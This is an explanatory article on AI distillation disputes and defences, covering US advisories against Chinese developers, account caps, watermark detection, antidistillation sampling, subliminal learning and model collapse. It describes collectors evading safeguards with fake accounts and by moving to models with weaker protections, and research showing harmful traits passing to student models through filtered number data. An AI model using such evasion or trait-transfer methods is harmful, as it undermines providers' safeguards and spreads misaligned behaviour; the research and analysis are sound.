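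The US government took up the issue in an April memo, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. One of the six, StepFun, isn't on Anthropic's list.

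The advisory is less carefully written than its official status suggests. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out after that period, and R1 had already come out in January 2025. At least some of the details must therefore be wrong or badly worded, though this doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent.

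China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, since American companies also use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In July, several independent researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. The advisory later asserted that Moonshot had trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, without setting out the evidence.

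Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, AsiaOne reports. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, also crediting advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Terms of use bind few collectors

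OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. To enforce such a term, a company has to identify who is behind an account, show that they trained a model on the outputs, and sue them in a court that can enforce its judgment against them. Fake accounts make it hard to identify the user. Someone who buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have accepted the terms, and Anthropic says SenseTime obtained some of its data this way.

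Distillation itself isn't illegal. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that US companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines it in actionable terms. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the United States had not put any Chinese AI company on its trade blacklist over distillation. Terms of use probably work best against established companies with assets and customers in the United States.

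### How many accounts does a daily cap require?

A daily cap on requests forces a large collector to use more accounts:

accounts needed = answers wanted / (daily cap × days each account lasts)

Suppose a collector wants a million answers in 30 days and the provider caps each account at 100 a day. If no account loses access, the collector needs 334 accounts. If the provider bans each one after three days, the collector needs 3,334. Lowering the cap to 10 a day would cause the same tenfold increase, but it would also restrict honest users. At a hypothetical price of $5 per account, the bans raise the collector's cost from about $1,700 to $17,000, which is still small for a company training a large model.

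The September figures show that a daily cap on requests per account would affect some collectors much more than others. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. With a cap of 100, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts. Moonshot's forwarded requests came from 5,380 accounts, with fewer than six a day from each, so no cap that ordinary customers would accept could have stopped them. A cap of 100 would not stop a small project either, since one account could collect 5,000 answers in 50 days.

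Providers look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to one organisation so it can act against them together. It can also require a suspicious user to prove their identity. The advisory recommends that companies compare findings, because a campaign spread across several providers may look small to each one.

Sharing also matters because one provider's success in preventing collection can move it elsewhere. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable after stronger safeguards degraded the results, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

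There is some evidence that defences against distillation now slow model development. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Zhipu missed a planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because these defences had improved, though that explanation comes from one anonymous person. Zhipu still released another model, GLM-5.4, that month.

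### A watermark's trace in the next model

A text watermark slightly favours certain words in certain contexts, and a model trained on marked text can learn the same bias. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed how to test for this. If the suspect model's weights are public, the investigator feeds it marked text, records the token it predicts next at each point, and scores those tokens with the watermark's secret key. The test counts each combination of context and next token only once, because repeated phrases could otherwise produce a false result.

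The trace can be far too weak to see in one answer. Suppose an unrelated model's tokens score 1 in 50% of cases and the suspect model's in 51%. Over 1,000 tokens, an unrelated model would score at least 51% by chance about one time in four, but over 100,000 tokens it would do so less than once in a billion times.

Sander and colleagues tested models with open weights and could detect the trace left by training on watermarked text even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A result that strong would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. They tested small models and watermarks older than SynthID, so the 5% figure may not apply to Claude or Gemini. Models available only through a company's website are also harder to test, because investigators can see their answers but not their predictions at each point in the text.

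The test can't settle the accusations above. Anthropic announced its text watermark only in August, after the collection periods in the table, so most of those exchanges were probably unmarked. A positive result also wouldn't prove a breach of contract, because a developer may have picked up marked text from public web pages without opening an account.

### Answers that teach less

A provider can also change the answers themselves. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this while the teacher is choosing each token. The software uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate how much learning a given token would harm the student's performance. It then adds that estimate to the token's usual score:

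new score = teacher's usual score + λ × estimated harm to the student

The teacher writes as usual when λ is zero and increasingly picks tokens that are poor training material as λ rises. In tests on mathematics problems, students trained on the altered reasoning did much worse than students trained on ordinary reasoning from an equally accurate teacher. The altered reasoning also harmed a student from a different model family than the stand-in. But higher settings made the teacher's own answers less accurate, including those given to honest users.

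Anthropic has deployed two simpler measures. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes saved conversations less useful for training. New developer accounts can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on. Both measures also make it harder for honest developers to find out why an agent made a mistake.

The American agencies recommend altering answers subtly, and only for suspected collectors. This protects most customers, but many could still be wrongly suspected. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to collectors, and its detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The provider would then send altered answers to 900 collectors and 9,990 honest customers. A customer whose account is banned can at least appeal, but one who receives subtly worse answers may never find out. An identity check seems much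 safer for accounts that may belong to a hospital or an engineering firm.

### Should companies be able to forbid distillation?

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and compares it to the open-source tradition of building on earlier software. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. In August, Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and said it had used distillation throughout training, according to Caixin Global.

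Distillation makes capable models cheaper to run, and labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It can also help new companies compete. A few companies now have the strongest models, and terms that stop customers from using answers they paid for to build rival models could keep it that way. OpenAI didn't contradict its complaint about Moonshot by signing the letter, because the letter distinguishes distillation from unlawful extraction, and its signatories ask for targeted rules against unlawful extraction.

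On the other hand, companies have less reason to pay for research if competitors can copy the results cheaply. Anthropic also argues that distillation weakens export controls on chips and that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The second point is true, but the developer of a distilled model can add its own safeguards. The missing safeguards are a reason to set safety standards for every powerful model, whether or not its developer used distillation.

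The strongest objection is to how some collectors got access. Using stolen cards, stolen keys or customers' private conversations is wrong whatever someone does with the outputs, and rules against it wouldn't affect a university that distils a model with permission. A general ban on training with another model's outputs would be much harder to justify, and it would be hard to apply because so much text on the web now comes from AI.

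### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers who train on another model's outputs usually first filter out anything false or harmful. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that this may not be enough. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything else, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12%.

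In a more worrying version of the experiment, the researchers trained student models on numbers generated by a model that had learned to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the students still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal models.

The likely explanation is that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's weights instead of a hidden message about owls. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change d gives the teacher its trait. Let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. In the simplest case, one small training step to imitate those outputs moves the student by a multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between that movement and d is then:

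d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

Because a square can't be negative, imitation never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the training examples are about. This argument applies only to small steps and requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. In the experiments, too, the effect mostly disappeared when the two came from different base models.

This makes subliminal learning a greater concern for a lab that trains new models on the outputs of its older ones than for a company that trains on a competitor's outputs. Kimi and Claude, for example, presumably started from different weights. A lab can reduce the risk by checking how the teacher behaves before using its data, or by choosing a teacher from another model family.

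A model trained on another model's outputs can gain abilities that those outputs barely cover, even when the two models are different. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation from a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities when the collected exchanges contain little about either. Its explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. The student may therefore still gain dangerous abilities if the frontier model refuses only the dangerous questions.

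### Model collapse and human data

The best-known warning about repeated reuse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, replaced the training text with text the model generated, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. When given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

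When models train on the outputs of earlier models, rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training text exactly, the chance that the next 1,000 sentences never mention the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn about the disease from that text.

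Fresh human text can bring it back. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data at each step, the models deteriorated much less. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. In a simple statistical model where each generation's output replaces the last, the error after ten generations is ten times the first generation's. If each generation's output joins all the earlier data, the error is:

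1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55 times the first generation's

It never exceeds about 1.64 times, however many generations follow. Experiments with language models also found that accumulating data avoided collapse.

This is a good reply to the prediction that AI text on the web will ruin future models, but synthetic data can still do harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that in some mathematical settings, even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The effect depends heavily on whether someone selects the data. A company distilling a stronger model keeps only the good answers, a step missing from the early collapse experiments. Collapse is therefore unlikely to stop others from imitating Claude by training on its outputs.

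Developers have a reason to keep archives of human writing and to know how much of their newer data came from AI. Watermarks can help them measure the AI share if companies can check for each other's marks.
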